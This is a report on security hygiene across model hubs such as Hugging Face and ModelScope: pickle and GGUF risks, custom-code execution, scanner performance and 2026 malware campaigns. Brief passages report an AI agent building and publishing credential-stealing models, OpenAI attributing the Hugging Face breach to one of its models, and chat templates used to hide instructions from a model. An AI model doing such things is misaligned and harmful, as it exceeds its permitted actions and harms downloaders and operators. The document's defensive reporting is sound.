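# Security hygiene on Hugging Face, ModelScope, Civitai, Kaggle and other model hubs

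## What a model hub does and where its security can fail

A model hub is a site or service where people can download trained AI models and usually upload their own. The largest is Hugging Face, which had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, in one or more files called checkpoints. It also contains settings files, a model card (the page describing the model's origin, purpose, training and limits) and sometimes Python code.

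Uploaders range from large AI companies to hobbyists. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, describe how a single landmark release often leads to thousands of derivatives, which users have trained further or compressed to fit a smaller machine. Huang (2026), who heads the chip maker Nvidia, reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and the two companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Hardly any of Hugging Face's users could check several gigabytes of numbers by eye, so they rely on the uploader, the hub and the loading software to keep the files harmless.

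The smaller hubs do different jobs. ModelScope and OpenCSG are general hubs based in China. Civitai specialises in image models, including LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model produces. Kaggle, a data-science site, ties its models to notebooks that run on Kaggle's machines. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub, the code-sharing site, using a script in each repository, and stores none itself (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). OpenMMLab is a reviewed collection of mostly computer-vision models. Ollama is a library for a program of the same name that runs language models on the user's computer.

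| Hub | Type | Operator | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | General, open uploads | Hugging Face; Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 | 3.27 million public model repositories (26 November 2026) |
| OpenCSG | General, open uploads, many mirrored repositories | OpenCSG, a company | 192,556 repositories (published January 2026) |
| ModelScope | General, open uploads | Alibaba, which launched it in 2022 | 68,736 repositories (published January 2026) |
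| Civitai | Image models, open uploads | Civitai, a company | No count |
| Kaggle Models | Public and private uploads beside hosted notebooks | Google, which bought Kaggle in 2017 | No count |
| PyTorch Hub | Loading tool and reviewed list; files stay on GitHub | The PyTorch project | 26 repositories (published January 2026) |
| OpenMMLab | Reviewed collection | OpenMMLab, an open-source project | 16 repositories (published January 2026) |
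| Ollama | Library for one local program | Ollama, a company | No count |

The first figure is Düzgün's, and the other four come from Siddiq and colleagues, who did not cover Civitai, Kaggle or Ollama. All five are counts of repositories, and one repository can hold many models, so the small numbers for OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub understate how many models they offer. The figures also go out of date quickly. Siddiq and colleagues put Hugging Face at about 2.1 million models in January 2026, and Düzgün's count ten months later is more than 50% higher.

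### From upload to loading

Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as an example. DeepSeek uploads the files to a repository under its account: weights, settings, and a Python file that defines how the program should read those settings. The hub stores the files and displays the model card. Some hubs also run a scanner that checks files for malware, dangerous imports or leaked passwords. Hugging Face scans every upload.

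A user then writes a few lines of Python that name the repository, usually with Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library downloads the settings and the weights, preferring a safetensors file if the repository has one. It then builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the trained ones. In Siddiq and colleagues' example, which loads DeepSeek-R1, the user also sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which lets the repository's Python files run on the user's machine.

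Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to interfere with this sequence. The attacker can copy a harmless model, add malicious code and upload the result as an improved version. The attacker can also take over a trusted publisher's account and alter the genuine repository, or tamper with the files between hub and user, for instance on a mirror (a copy of the repository on another service) or in the local folder where the library keeps past downloads. Hugging Face advises users of custom code to request a specific revision of a repository, identified by its fingerprint. This protects well against a later takeover of the account, but not if the chosen revision was already malicious.

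### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

How much an attacker can do with the weights file itself depends on its format. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years it was the usual format for models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the danger comes from two kinds of instruction, one that fetches a function by name from the user's Python installation and one that calls that function with arguments from the file. Pickle needs both for legitimate use because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it.

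A pickle file can only name existing functions, not contain new ones, but this does little to limit an attacker because Python has a built-in function that runs text as code. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a pickle that stores the sentence "my friend needs to know this", plus an extra instruction that prints a teasing message. When the file is loaded, the message appears first, followed by the stored sentence, intact. The extra code has already run by the time the user receives the data, and the data show no sign of it. An attacker would replace the printed message with something harmful.

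Python's *pickle* documentation includes a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." According to Digregorio and colleagues, PyTorch has a weights-only setting that accepts numerical arrays and simple values and refuses to import anything else during loading. The risk of a pickle therefore depends on the loading program as well as the file, and a hub that accepts pickles cannot control which setting its users choose.

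Safetensors removes the instructions. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data (documented in Hugging Face's technical notes for the project). The header lists each tensor (a block of numbers) with its type, shape and position in the file. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The loader has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker can't misuse one as in the pickle example. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a 100-megabyte cap on the header also stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

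A flaw in the loader could still make a well-designed format unsafe, so Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside audit of safetensors in 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution in the code as it stood then, though they did find imprecise passages in the format's specification.

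A format that stores data instead of instructions can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two tools that save whole models with their structure written in JSON, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. In one case, a Keras file named an ordinary Python function where it should have named a model layer, and Keras imported the function and ran it. The Keras developers fixed this flaw in version 3.9 by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules. The flaw was in the loader, which turned text into function calls, rather than in JSON itself. Safetensors avoids this problem by storing the weights and leaving the model's structure to other software, which the user must also get.

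GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, stores metadata along with the weights. Under the specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, a GGUF file starts with an identifying code, a version number and two counts. These are followed by named metadata entries, a table giving each tensor's name, dimensions and position, padding, and finally the weights. One required metadata entry names the model's architecture, but the file contains no code for building it, so the program that opens the file must already know how. The specification mentions including a description of the computation only as a possible future extension.

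One metadata entry in a GGUF file, the chat template, is a short script in a language called Jinja. It converts a conversation into the layout a given model requires. Chat models receive a conversation as a single run of text, with special markers showing where each speaker begins. These markers differ from model to model, as NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* illustrates with two recent examples. According to Düzgün, the C++ programs that run GGUF files process the template in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system fail, but an attacker can still use the template to give the model hidden instructions. Models in other formats have the same kind of template in a separate file.

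GGUF is also less strict than safetensors about file length. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts the header points to and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a complete executable. The executable stays inert until something else extracts it. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects any file whose listed tensors do not fill it exactly.

### Custom code

A repository can hold weights in the safest format available and still run an attacker's program, because custom code is loaded separately from the weights. A settings file can describe a model made of standard parts, but a researcher who invents a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another) has to supply the Python that implements it. Without that code, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. When the user grants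 permission, the library imports files with certain names from the repository and runs them with all the powers of the user's account. In the developer discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, many users wrongly assumed that the permission covered only the loading of descriptive data.

An attack by this route depends little on the weights, as a case from 24 November 2026 shows. The security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's findings, reports that the settings file points the library to the attacker's Python files, which run before the library reads any weights. The agent's second model had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no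 sign of a real victim.

### Harm to the downloader and harm to third parties

Security hygiene covers two problems that need different remedies. The first is harm to the person who downloads, which includes the stolen credentials just described. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes another case. An unknown party imitated an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter, copied its model card almost word for word and added a Python file that fetched password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository reached the site's list of trending models and had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. The download count does not show how many people were harmed, because the malware ran only for those who started the scripts and because, as Düzgün points out, Hugging Face's counter does not count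 people.

A model that works exactly as its downloader wishes can harm third parties, as with image models that depict real people without their consent and language models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". How much harm they do is harder to establish, because the tags show only what uploaders advertise, and people also want such models for fiction or security research.

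Scanners don't help with this second problem, because an abliterated model can be a flawless safetensors file with no malware in it. Any remedy would have to be moderation, meaning rules about permitted content and staff or software that remove what breaks them. Moderation does little against a trojan in a model with an innocent description. A hub can be strict about one problem and lax about the other, so a verdict on its "security" is close to useless unless it specifies which one it covers. The same file can also contain both harms. The largest malware campaign that Düzgün found on Hugging Face used two models that the attacker offered as uncensored.

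### Comparing hubs: four points and three kinds of evidence

Hubs differ in the formats they accept, their scanning, their documentation and their moderation, all of which affect these harms. The evidence about these features varies in strength. A documented policy establishes what the operator publicly committed to do on a certain date. An observed practice is something a person saw the hub do in particular cases, such as putting a warning on a test file. A measured result is a count or rate over a defined set of models, and it applies only to that set and the tool that did the counting.

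A hub's format policy is the list of file types it accepts, prefers or refuses. Support for safetensors is weak evidence by itself, because a hub can support it and still accept pickles. Watching a loading tool run can show which file it picks when a repository offers both. Measuring how much pickle is still in use requires counting repositories or, better, downloads. Operators' own pages can also be inconsistent. Hugging Face's page on pickle describes safetensors as an experiment, while its loading guide treats it as the first choice.

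A hub's published scanning policy should list the scanners, when they run and what happens to a file that fails. The hub may flag the file, which warns the downloader but leaves it available, or block the download. Outsiders can check what the hub does in practice by uploading test files and reading the labels, as Digregorio and colleagues did on Hugging Face with demonstrations of the flaws they had found. Measuring a scanner's accuracy properly requires finding the share of malicious files it catches and the share of harmless files it flags by mistake.

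An operator that publishes nothing about scanning is hard to assess, because it may scan without announcing it. In their October 2025 account of hub practices, Siddiq and colleagues made it a rule to report only documented or observable behaviour. That rule is easy to break. Digregorio and colleagues first write that TensorFlow Hub, a Google-run collection that has since moved to Kaggle, makes no public mention of automated scanning. Some pages later they write that it does not perform systematic scanning, a much stronger claim that the lack of a public statement cannot establish.

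Documentation includes the model card, the warnings on a model's page and any proof of who uploaded it. A rule that requires a card is a policy, a card on a given page is an observation, and the share of models with a completed card is a measurement. None of these shows that a card is true. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, had a copied card. Proof of origin is stronger but narrower evidence. Uploaders to Hugging Face can sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face notes that a signature guarantees only where a file came from, not that the file is safe.

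A hub's content policy shows what the operator forbids, and a removal shows that the operator acted at least once. Measuring how well moderation works would require knowing how much forbidden material is still on the site after a stated period. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of uncensored models stayed up. That is good evidence of uneven treatment, but calculating a rate of failed enforcement would also require checking how many of those models break Hugging Face's written policy.

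## Hugging Face: scanning every upload and labelling the results

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit (a recorded change to the repository), according to its *Malware Scanning* as of July 2026. A scan can take a few minutes, and files appear on the site before it finishes. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed, and a visitor can't tell which.

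### What each scanner reads

ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, scans for malware in general. It can detect a known Windows trojan in a model repository, but it has no specific support for machine-learning formats. Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. A malicious pickle may contain no conventional malware, only a short instruction that makes Python run a command.

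PickleScan covers some of that gap. It reads a pickle's instructions without running them and lists everything the file would import. Hugging Face displays the list next to the file and highlights any imports that look suspicious. The demonstration pickle described earlier imports Python's `exec` function to print its extra message, so `exec` appears in the list.

The scan's accuracy depends on its lists of safe and unsafe imports. Hugging Face maintains these on a best-effort basis, does not audit Python packages, and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". If an obscure package has a function that runs commands, the scanner may not treat that function as dangerous until someone adds it to the list. In the same documentation, Hugging Face proposes a stricter rule that would flag any import missing from an approved list. This would catch unfamiliar functions, but it would also flag harmless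 models that use an unusual library.

Hugging Face also searches uploads for leaked passwords and access keys. In September 2024 it announced that it would use the open-source tool TruffleHog for this. TruffleHog looks for text that resembles a credential and, where it can, tries the credential to see whether it still works. If it does, Hugging Face emails the owner. This check mostly protects the uploader and anyone else who relies on the leaked key, so it is little help in judging whether a model is safe to load.

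Two security companies supply further scanners. Protect AI's Guardian has checked Hugging Face models since October 2024. It compares files with a catalogue of threats, each specific to a framework or file format. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Guardian also unpacks archives inside archives, because attackers use compression to hide code. It also examines what the code in a pickle could do when it runs. By April 2025 the company had added checks for Joblib files (a relative of pickle), llamafiles (models packaged with the program that runs them), and TensorFlow models with a backdoor built into their structure. Some of its new checks come from a bounty programme that pays outside researchers to report ways of attacking model files. The programme had produced more than 200 reports by April 2025.

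The other company is JFrog, whose scanner also looks inside model files for harmful code. Visitors see its verdict next to Protect AI's. In October 2025, Hugging Face also announced a link to VirusTotal, Google's service for pooling the results of many antivirus programs. It uses a file's fingerprint to check whether VirusTotal already has a record of the file, which helps against copies of known malware but much less against new malware. In July 2026, the menu of Hugging Face's security documentation listed Protect AI and JFrog but not VirusTotal.

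Parts of Hugging Face's documentation are out of date. The pickle page still lists only ClamAV and the import scan, although other pages cover secrets scanning and both outside companies. Someone who read only the pickle page would underestimate what Hugging Face does.

### Flagged, blocked or disabled

Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face combines the scanners' verdicts by taking the most severe, so a single "Unsafe" makes the whole result "Unsafe". If no scanner reports an issue, the label is "Safe". When at least one file in a repository has a bad result, visitors see a warning message. Hugging Face advises the owner to delete the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

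As of July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation of malware and pickle scanning describes badges and warnings but no automatic block on downloads. Someone who ignores the warning, or who downloads through a Python script and never opens the web page, can still get a flagged file. Protect AI offers automatic blocking only to companies that are Guardian customers, not through the free service on Hugging Face.

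Disabling a repository is a separate step from labelling it. Hugging Face has disabled repositories in several cases after outside researchers reported malware, and in one case it cited a breach of its terms of service. Its content rules are a separate ground for removal and also cover models that contain no malware. Since a warning does not stop downloads, protection against a repository that the scanners miss depends mostly on how quickly someone notices it and Hugging Face responds.

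### What Protect AI's totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That is nearly seven issues per affected model. If each affected model is one repository, about 3.7% of the repositories had at least one issue.

Guardian counts risky features, so neither the 352,000 figure nor the 51,700 figure is a count of attacks. It treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the code's purpose. Protect AI's reason is that attackers can make harmful code look innocent, so a scanner that relied on apparent intent would miss some of it. The policy is sensible for a warning system, but it also flags harmless code. For example, Guardian flags Keras Lambda layers, which wrap a developer's own Python inside a model, even though many developers use them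 for harmless calculations.

Protect AI also doesn't separate "unsafe" from "suspicious" results or say how many models its staff examined and confirmed as malicious. The company sells the scanner, so a large total helps its marketing. The figures are still useful as evidence of how much of Hugging Face's content could run code on loading, but they don't show how much of it was built to cause harm.

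A file containing a working exploit may come from a security researcher rather than a criminal. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an earlier set of flagged models on Hugging Face. About 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets someone else control it. Many of these, including one called goober2, came from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made them. If so, a count of exploits overstates the number of attackers. The files are still unsafe to load, because a reverse shell works the same way whoever made it.

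Studies that look specifically for malicious models find far fewer. Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month monitoring effort on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts. That count is likely to be too low, because it covers only what the researchers recognised, whereas Protect AI's is likely to be too high. The true number of attacks probably lies between the two, but neither source narrows the range much.

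### The Milan test

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano ran the most informative public test of these scanners. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded undisguised exploits for the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, each of which opened a command shell. For comparison, they added ordinary Keras models, some with no Lambda layer, some with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and one with a Lambda layer that opened a shell. They ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanner companies had time to react.

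| Uploaded file | Malicious | PickleScan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, Python function in place of a layer | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, exploit that switches off the loader's safe mode | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer, older file format | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
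| Keras, harmful Lambda layer, current file format | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, two different exploits (two files) | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with a Skops file extension | Yes | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (two files) | No | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
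| Keras, no Lambda layer (two files) | No | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled. It labelled two of the four harmless files "Safe" and the other two "Unsafe".

Neither ClamAV nor PickleScan caught anything. This was expected of ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and most of the files were outside PickleScan's scope. PickleScan's one clear failure was the malicious pickle with a Skops extension, which it reported as "not a pickle". When the researchers uploaded the same file under other names, PickleScan flagged it with some extensions and missed it with others. It determined the file type from the name, which an uploader can choose freely.

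Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files, but the pickle was the only one both detected. Only Protect AI caught the Keras file that puts a Python function where a layer should be. Hugging Face had already announced new Protect AI checks that covered this flaw. Only JFrog caught the two harmful Lambda layers. This is a fairly good argument for using several scanners and taking the worst verdict, since the two together caught five files and each alone caught three.

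Taking the worst verdict also passes every false alarm on to the final label. Both companies flagged the Lambda layers that did nothing. Protect AI's "Suspicious" is defensible, given its policy of flagging any code that could run. JFrog's verdict is harder to defend, because its report said the layers contained malicious code. Oddly, in the current Keras format, Protect AI flagged the harmless Lambda layer and passed the harmful one. Digregorio and colleagues worry that people who see many such warnings will stop paying attention to them.

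The worst results in the test were for the two Skops exploits. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share traditional machine-learning models, yet none of the scanners supported the format. Protect AI returned "No issue", JFrog returned "not a model", and Hugging Face displayed these results as "Safe". A label such as "format not supported" would have been accurate and would have given users a reason to be careful. With the existing label, users cannot distinguish a file that passed inspection from one that no scanner could inspect.

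Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 of 53 said that a hub with integrated scanners would make them more comfortable about loading a shared model. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, so the exact share does not mean much. But the result fits the expectation that a "Safe" label would reassure users.

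Eleven files are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the researchers chose them to probe particular weaknesses. The companies may also have improved their scanners since. The misses still matter because the exploits were public and undisguised, and a real attacker would have had good reason to disguise them.

### Pickles that get past PickleScan

PickleScan had missed malicious files in real uploads before the Milan test. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. The files used an unusual kind of compression, and the pickles inside were damaged partway through. The malicious instructions came first, so they ran before the loader reached the damage and stopped. PickleScan returned an error and did not flag the files. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report, and PickleScan can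 now find dangerous instructions in a damaged pickle.

In December 2025 JFrog published three more flaws in PickleScan, each of which could let a malicious model through. One involved misleading file extensions, much like the Milan team's renamed pickle. Another involved damaged archives that PyTorch would open but the scanner would not. The third involved gaps in how the scanner matched imports against its list of dangerous ones. PickleScan's maintainer had already fixed all three in a September 2025 release.

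These cases all arise because the scanner interprets a file differently from the program that loads it. Loading programs often accept broken or mislabelled files, so a scanner has to interpret those exactly as the loader will. Each fix removes one difference, but attackers can look for another. Restricting what the loader accepts, or avoiding pickle, removes the cause.

A small case from March 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted despite those fixes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that claimed to hold a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It held no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. The file had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner either showed "No issue" or was still waiting to run. Hugging Face has since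 removed the model. Ten kilobytes is far too small for a language model, so comparing the file's size with the model card's description would have raised suspicion where the scanners did not.

### Impersonation in 2026

The other large cases of 2026 relied on a trusted name and Python code rather than a clever file format. The best known is the fake, password-stealing copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter described earlier. Its model card matched the original except for an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader, then fetched its real commands from a public website for storing text snippets.

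That last step let the attacker change the malware at any time without changing the repository, which would have triggered a new scan. The repository contained only a script that fetched something from elsewhere, so a scanner could not have found the password stealer there and would have had to judge the script's behaviour suspicious.

HiddenLayer reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had machine-made names in one of two patterns, either a first and last name plus three digits or an adjective and a noun plus four. Some also followed an account that had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious script two weeks earlier.

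HiddenLayer offers no comparable breakdown of the downloads. But 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is more than 13,000 an hour for an unknown account, and someone who had bought or built hundreds of fake accounts to add likes would have had little trouble requesting a file repeatedly. The figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the number of victims. It probably did help attract some, because hurried users rely on high download counts and the trending list. An attacker who can fake popularity gets a kind of endorsement from the hub without having to fool any scanner.

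The fake Qwen2 models that appeared in September 2026 targeted a narrower group, people who run models on servers with graphics cards using the programs Xinference and GPUStack. Such servers are valuable for mining cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The attacker presented the models as small test versions of Qwen2. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026).

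The malware could run only if the user allowed custom code by enabling `trust_remote_code`. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted any other miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so removing the miner does not necessarily clean the machine.

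Hugging Face's automated checks did not detect the threat. Antipov explains that the Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect what the Python code was doing. This gap is more serious than the ones in PickleScan, because a Python file that installs malware can look much like one that installs something a model needs, and a list of forbidden imports does not distinguish them. One of the credential-stealing models from November 2026 that ThreatRoundup described also triggered no warning.

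The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, and the most popular accounted for 28,412 of them by 28 October. Pluto's researchers warn that downloads should not be counted as infected servers. Antipov does not report finding that the attacker inflated the numbers. This differs from the Privacy Filter case, but it does not show that the downloads were genuine.

The attacker's income gives a better idea of the harm. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed, so the campaign did infect real computers. The small income suggests that it infected far fewer than 28,000, although a reverse shell on even a few company servers could do damage that mining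 income doesn't reflect.

Removal was only partly effective. The first wave was discovered because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. One later variant could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such programs, and take over the host machine. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main malicious model, but a copy under another account was still available. Exact copies of a file already judged malicious are among the easier things for a hub to detect automatically, so this failure is harder to excuse than missing the original.

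Hugging Face responded faster in the November case, on the same day, and the attacker made this easier. According to ThreatRoundup, the AI agent that built the first fake model, a supposed variant of Meta's Llama, set off its own malware 14 seconds after the upload. The malware sent stolen data back to Hugging Face, where it exposed the agent's own access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name. The malware that Düzgün found in GGUF files the same month was hidden differently, after the end of the model's data.

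Overall, the weak points in the 2026 cases were custom code and trust signals more than weights files. An unfamiliar account asking users to enable `trust_remote_code` or run a script by hand is therefore a better warning sign than the presence or absence of a badge.

### The July 2026 intrusion and the Nvidia purchase

In July 2026 an attacker got into part of Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small hosted applications). The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. OpenAI later said one of its models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging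 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, Stan wrote in October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December, the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to models from every developer and not require Nvidia's hardware.

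## ModelScope and OpenCSG: Chinese hubs and their mirrored models

The attacker who spread cryptocurrency miners in fake Qwen2 models had accounts on ModelScope and Hugging Face, and both hubs deleted them after complaints. ModelScope therefore acts on at least some malware reports, but there is much less evidence that it or its Chinese competitor OpenCSG looks for malware before anyone complains. Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, neither hub documented any automated scanning of uploads.

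### ModelScope

Alibaba Cloud launched ModelScope on 3 November 2022 with hundreds of models (Alibaba Cloud, 2022). ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) describes the site as a non-profit community that Alibaba founded with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. Alibaba Cloud later opened an English-language version with models from users, Chinese start-ups such as Baichuan and Zhipu, and Alibaba Cloud itself.

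Siddiq and colleagues class ModelScope as "trust-all", meaning that any user can upload and the hub does not verify uploads. Their main source on scanning is the GitHub page for ModelScope's software, which may not describe checks run on the hub's own servers. They could have missed a scanner described only in ModelScope's Chinese help pages. It is unclear whether ModelScope has added scanning in the fourteen months since.

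It is also unclear whether ModelScope checks an uploader's identity. LobeChat's *ModelScope*, a setup guide for a chat program, tells users to link an Alibaba Cloud account before they call ModelScope's hosted models, but the rule for uploading may be different.

According to Siddiq and colleagues, ModelScope warns about `trust_remote_code` only after the download. A downloaded Python file does nothing until a program runs it, so the warning can still help if it appears before the model loads. But if the user runs the code anyway, ModelScope provides no isolated environment for it.

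ModelScope's own Python library has also had a flaw, similar to the Keras one described earlier. In version 1.25.0, an attacker could execute arbitrary code by naming a crafted module in a settings file, according to GitLab's *ModelScope is vulnerable to arbitrary code injection via a crafted module*.

### OpenCSG

A Beijing company, OpenTrans Technology, runs OpenCSG. OpenCSG's *User Agreement*, in a copy from July 2025, requires people to register and log in, with a password or a code sent to their phone, before they use its models or datasets. Some functions may also require real-name authentication, and OpenCSG can refuse or end service if the details are false. The rules on registration do not name those functions, so it is unclear whether uploading a model is one of them.

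According to OpenCSG's *创建模型仓库* ("Creating a model repository"), a logged-in user starts an upload with a short form, choosing a name, a licence and whether the model is public. The user then goes straight to the new repository, which already contains a model card to fill in.

OpenCSG's users promise not to create or spread viruses deliberately, and it can delete content and suspend or close accounts. These rules don't help it find attackers. Siddiq and colleagues found community guidelines in OpenCSG's documentation but no explicit warning about custom code. Someone who loads a model with custom code from OpenCSG therefore depends on the permission setting in their own software.

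OpenCSG also develops CSGHub, open-source software that companies can install to run a private hub. Its *Release Notes*, as of 4 December 2026, cover CSGHub up to version 2.7.0. Version 2.1.0 added content moderation with Qwen3-Guard, a language model that classifies text. It also gave the enterprise edition a sensitive-word detector that customers can run on their own machines. Version 2.6.0 fixed several flaws in CSGHub, including one that leaked credentials into its logs.

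None of the notes mentions a malware scanner for uploaded models. But they describe the software, and OpenCSG could run further checks on its public site without listing them in the notes. "No scanning documented" is therefore still the right description for OpenCSG in December 2026.

### What Chinese law requires of the hubs

OpenCSG's identity checks and content review follow from Chinese law. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, services that let people publish information must collect users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who withholds them. When such a service finds illegal information, it must stop the information from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

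A second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using software to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by technical or manual means. OpenCSG's agreement uses almost the same words, and it forbids "reactionary, pornographic, violent" and insulting content. The agreement treats anyone who uploads a deep-synthesis model as a technical supporter or service provider, who must follow the deep-synthesis rules, the Cybersecurity Law and China's laws on data security and personal information. OpenCSG accepts no liability for these uploaders' models.

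OpenCSG's list does not include China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated content to the public in China, but exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A downloadable model file is not obviously such a service, but a demo that runs on the hub's own machines looks much more like one. The duties attached to a model could therefore depend on how the hub presents it.

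The 2017 text of China's Cybersecurity Law forbids people to put malicious programs in software they distribute. A download service that knows a user has done so must stop serving that user and remove the software. Because this duty depends on knowledge, a hub that deletes a malicious model after a complaint could satisfy it without ever scanning uploads, assuming the rule treats model hubs as software download services.

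Strict control of political or sexual content is therefore weak evidence that a hub controls malware well. The two jobs also need different tools. A sensitive-word filter can check a model card or a chatbot's answer, but it can miss a pickle that opens a reverse shell, because the file may contain no forbidden word.

Alibaba Cloud sells content moderation and malware detection as separate products. Its *Content Moderation* page describes a service that checks stored images for pornography, politically sensitive material, terrorism and violence. *恶意文件检测SDK* ("Malicious file detection SDK") describes a service that checks for ransomware, mining programs and other common malware.

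The malware product unpacks archives only if the customer turns that on. This matters for models because an ordinary PyTorch file is a ZIP archive with the pickle inside. It is unclear whether ModelScope uses either product.

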